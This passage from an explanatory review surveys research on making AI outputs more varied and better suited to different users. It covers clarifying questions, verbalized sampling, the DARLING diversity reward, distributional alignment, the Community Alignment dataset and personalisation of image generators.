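The calculation changes when one group contains 90 per cent of users. An AI that asks nothing and always follows the majority guesses 8.2 details correctly on average. Even if one question revealed the user's group with certainty, the AI would guess nine details with 90 per cent accuracy, for an average of 8.1. Asking nothing is therefore the best policy on average. Under this policy, users in the majority get about nine details they like, while users in the minority get about one.

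A company could avoid this by giving more weight to the users it serves worst. However, Park and colleagues proved that fairer treatment doesn't always make outputs more varied. With two equal groups and no extra weight, the AI uses a user's answers to its questions only to decide which group the user belongs to, so it produces one of two versions. A moderate extra weight can lead it to ask more questions and produce more versions. In the extreme case, where only the worst outcome counts, questions no longer help, so the best policy is to ask none and give everyone the same mixture of the two groups' tastes.

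Park and colleagues also applied their approach to 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, with a smaller penalty for each question. Four questions gave the highest average satisfaction. When they gave much more weight to the worst-served people, the best number rose to nine and then to all ten. Greater weight on fairness consistently led to more questions in these data, without the reversal seen in the theory. The researchers used existing rankings, so the result doesn't show how many questions people would tolerate.

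The model also assumes that the AI has learned how tastes vary across the population. If its training data include few people from a minority, it may fail to choose the question that would identify them. Still, unlike a profile, a question shows the user which details are undecided and offers alternatives before the AI chooses one.

### Asking for several answers

Users can get more variety from an existing model by changing the request. Zhang, Yu and colleagues describe a method called verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for five answers to the same request, each with an estimate of its probability. The user can also ask only for unusual answers, such as those with a probability below 0.10.

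Their explanation is that a narrow model gives the most typical response to any request. For a request for a joke, that is one familiar joke, but for a request for several jokes with probabilities, it is a varied set. The model writes these probabilities as part of its text, and they don't have to match its internal ones. But when the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name American states this way, its average estimates were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text.

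An ordinary request for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" produced three openings in which a woman called Elara vanishes, leaving one side of the bed cold. Verbalized sampling produced openings about an email from a friend who has moved to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a disc jockey collapsing mid-song.

Across poems, stories and jokes, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied, measured with embeddings. Each method produced the same total number of answers, so the gain did not come from generating more of them. People also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

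| Task | One answer at a time | Five in a list | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also applied the method to successive versions of Tülu 3 70B. After preference training, poems produced by ordinary requests had 23.8 per cent of the base model's variety, while those produced by verbalized sampling had 66.8 per cent. The model had therefore kept much of the variety missing from its ordinary responses, and users could recover it without access to the training.

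The basic version lowered quality, according to an AI judge, especially in smaller models. Larger models avoided the drop when they reasoned before answering or produced their answers over several turns. The user also has to read five answers and choose one, which takes more effort than accepting a default.

The probabilities in verbalized sampling may not add much. For jokes, asking for a plain list produced most of the improvement. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking a model for all the answers it could give, or worse. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8 per cent of the valid answers with the plain request and 87.2 per cent when also asked for probabilities, with up to 100 answers allowed in each case. A small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities. A model that writes its answers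 together can avoid repeating earlier ones, and this may matter more than the probabilities.

Rewording a request for a single answer can help too. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about" a subject, using the same 15 models and 12 subjects as in their re-analysis of *Artificial Hivemind*. One was an instruction to consider what most language models would write and then choose a different approach. The most effective one described the model as a poet known for startling images. With that prompt, a measure of how many directions the embeddings spread in rose from 43.7 to 120.2.

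They found less evidence that the rewordings produced more ideas. Among answers with an identifiable idea, the share using the most common one fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent with the strongest rewordings, but the share of answers with no identifiable idea roughly doubled, from 20 per cent to between 39 and 45 per cent. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could be due to chance. Some of the measured variety may therefore come from obscure writing, and the researchers did not test whether the metaphors were good.

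Even so, the results weaken the original study's claim that restoring variety requires changes to training. That claim rested mainly on the failure of one method of sampling tokens, and Schaeffer and colleagues found little evidence that the method increases variety at all. They point out that a company could add a better prompt to a model's standing instructions, so that users wouldn't have to type it. This would take less effort, but people who wanted a plain metaphor would then get startling images by default.

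### Rewarding answers that differ

Developers can also change what training rewards. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, present a method called DARLING that gives each answer this reward:

reward = quality × diversity

The model writes several answers to a request. A reward model scores each one for quality, and another program identifies which ones have essentially the same meaning. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning.

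In their example, a model writes four jokes about programming, two of which rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each of these two differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity is 2/3. The other jokes have a diversity of 1. If all four have a quality of 0.6, the "bug" jokes each get a reward of 0.4 and the others get 0.6. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more common, so the "bug" jokes become rarer. A bad joke can't get a high reward just by being different, because a quality of 0.3 limits its reward to at most 0.3.

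Suppose a model can tell two jokes, with qualities of 1.0 and 0.8. Ordinary training with a weak penalty would make it tell the better one almost every time. With DARLING's reward and a large group of answers, the reward for the better joke falls as that joke becomes more common. Training tends to settle where the better joke makes up 56 per cent of the answers, because both jokes then receive the same reward, about 0.44.

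Li and colleagues trained each of two Llama models twice on 10,000 requests from real users, once with the quality term alone and once with both terms. The table shows how many clearly different answers each version gave per request in a standard test, and how often GPT-4o preferred its answers to a reference model's, after correcting for length.

| Version | 8B: different answers | 8B: preferred | 70B: different answers | 70B: preferred |
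|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 5.28 | 31.9% | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| Quality × diversity | 5.49 | 55.2% | 4.26 | 80.4% |

Training for quality alone more than halved the variety of the smaller model's answers. DARLING restored that variety and also produced answers that the judge rated higher. Li and colleagues think that the extra variety helped the models find better answers during training. If so, developers don't always have to give up quality to get variety.

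The number of different answers may overstate DARLING's variety, because the program that rewarded variety and the test that measured it were trained on the same human judgements. The quality scores come from AI systems, and the reward model still has whatever preferences were in its training data. The method also needs people to label which answers are equivalent. Generating eight answers per request adds little computation, because the quality-only version also generated eight.

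DARLING changes the model for everyone and doesn't let users choose how much variety they want. *PRISM* (2026) argues that existing methods rarely let people get variety on demand, and proposes a way to control it. It aims partly to help models explore during later training, but its results on this are from mathematics and programming, so they provide little evidence about taste.

### Matching the spread of people's answers

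A reward for diversity has no natural stopping point, because every additional difference increases it. Skobelev and colleagues instead aimed for the variety found among people, tuning small chatbots on real survey answers until two of a model's answers matched about as often as two people's did.

The chance that two people's answers match and the chance that two of the model's answers match provably differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence between people's answers and the model's. If the divergence is 0.01, for example, the gap is at most 10 percentage points. Ordinary training on examples reduces this divergence, so enough human answers should bring the model's variety close to the human level without any special reward.

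In the surveys, this took about 3,000 answers. Training on fewer sometimes made a model's answers less varied. One model began close to the human level, but early in its training on an American survey, its answers matched each other 2.2 times as often as people's did. It recovered as the researchers added more data.

Skobelev and colleagues also tested the same four models on programming problems. Two of them wrote more varied programs than people did, so a model can have too much variety as well as too little. Training on human solutions made these two models less varied.

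Human examples are easy to get for surveys but much harder for poems or party plans, because answers collected online may come from chatbots, as Schaeffer and colleagues warn.

Training on the spread of human answers can also weaken a model's other abilities. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Nelson Jo (2026) tuned a very small Llama model on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as "Besides books, name something people read." Of 100 people, 49 said magazines and 43 said newspapers. Before tuning, the model failed to give any of the survey's answers to about 30 per cent of the questions. After tuning, this fell to 20 per cent on questions it hadn't seen. But Jo reports that the tuned model lost creative ability on other tasks. A larger model might be less affected, but the result is a reason to test a model's other abilities after restoring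 variety in one area.

### Showing raters real alternatives

All methods that learn from people's choices depend on the options those people are given. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model offers only secular replies, users' ratings can't reveal this difference.

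Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose between four answers to each of 20 everyday requests. The researchers had selected three of the answers to represent different values. They placed people's choices on two scales from research on world values, one from traditional to secular and the other from security to self-expression. They then placed 21 language models on the same scales, based on the models' answers to the requests.

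People in every country varied widely on both scales, but the models' answers in English were almost all secular and self-expressive. Only 41 per cent of people's scores fell within the range the models covered. Part of the difference in spread comes from the method, since each person's score averaged fewer requests than a model's did and so varied more by chance, but this can't explain why all 21 models leaned in the same direction.

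Developers usually collect candidate answers by sampling a model several times. Only 15 per cent of sets of four answers produced this way included a traditional one, and 30 per cent included one that emphasised security. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four answers at once, representing "diverse values", these figures rose to 60 and 53 per cent. The method resembles verbalized sampling, but the researchers used it to give raters a better choice.

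An experiment then tested whether the choice of candidates affects what a model can learn. An AI judge acted as a rater who always preferred one kind of value, such as traditional values. The researchers used its choices to tune models, then had it compare each tuned model with the original. When the candidates came from ordinary sampling, even from 21 different models, the tuned models expressed the preferred value better than the originals only about half the time, so the tuning had barely changed them. When one model wrote varied candidates together, the figure rose to about 70 to 90 per cent.

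The judge's preferences were the same throughout, which is strong evidence that the candidates caused the difference. This confirms that a company can collect any number of votes and still fail to learn a common preference. However, the experiment covered only broad values. Asking for diverse values wouldn't necessarily produce a range of humour or drawing styles, so someone has to decide which kinds of variety matter.

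Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, which lets developers see how opinions differ. Annotators also gave written reasons for 44 per cent of their choices.

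A developer who trained an ordinary reward model on the dataset would still combine everyone's preferences into one score for each answer. To make use of the disagreement in the data, the developer has to fit separate scores for different people or groups, or train the generative model to offer several answers.

### Variety that suits the user

More variety doesn't necessarily give people more of what they want. When a user asked for one shop to try first for a leather wallet, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model named Amazon all four times before training with DARLING, and Fossil, Coach and Bellroy (twice) afterwards. The change probably sends customers to more businesses, but it helps the user only if the new suggestions are at least as good.

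The example of the grieving user shows more clearly why variety and control are both needed. If half of a model's replies were religious and half were secular, its output would reflect a population divided equally between the two, but each person would still get the wrong kind of reply half the time. If the model could write both kinds well, it could use a profile or a short question to give nearly everyone a suitable reply.

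Personalisation will probably make different users' pictures less alike, but it may also make each user's own pictures more alike. A study that compared users would then find less homogenisation, even though each user might find their own pictures more repetitive. Midjourney users can counter this somewhat by switching between multiple profiles or borrowing other people's codes, but only if they go looking for a change.

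A profile also can't supply a style that the generator can no longer make. ViPer steers Stable Diffusion without retraining it, so it depends on what Stable Diffusion can already do. The tests of unpolished pictures showed that heavy aesthetic training can make a generator worse at following requests that go against its default. A user of such a generator might need a differently trained model, even with an accurate profile.

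Personalisation does not change the shared default, and may reduce the pressure to change it, since people who can correct their own pictures have less reason to complain. Krea's staff chose their model's style, and OpenAI consulted the public but made the final decisions itself. Community Alignment offers its annotators better choices, but developers still decide whether to use the results and how to combine them.

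Showing users more varied pictures to rate could also improve their personal profiles. If a user rates 200 pairs of pictures that all have the same polished look, the ratings can't show that the user would prefer something rougher. A company that deliberately included rough, plain and unfamiliar pictures could discover this preference much sooner. However, some users would have to rate more pictures they disliked, and the company would have to show pictures its own model rarely produces.
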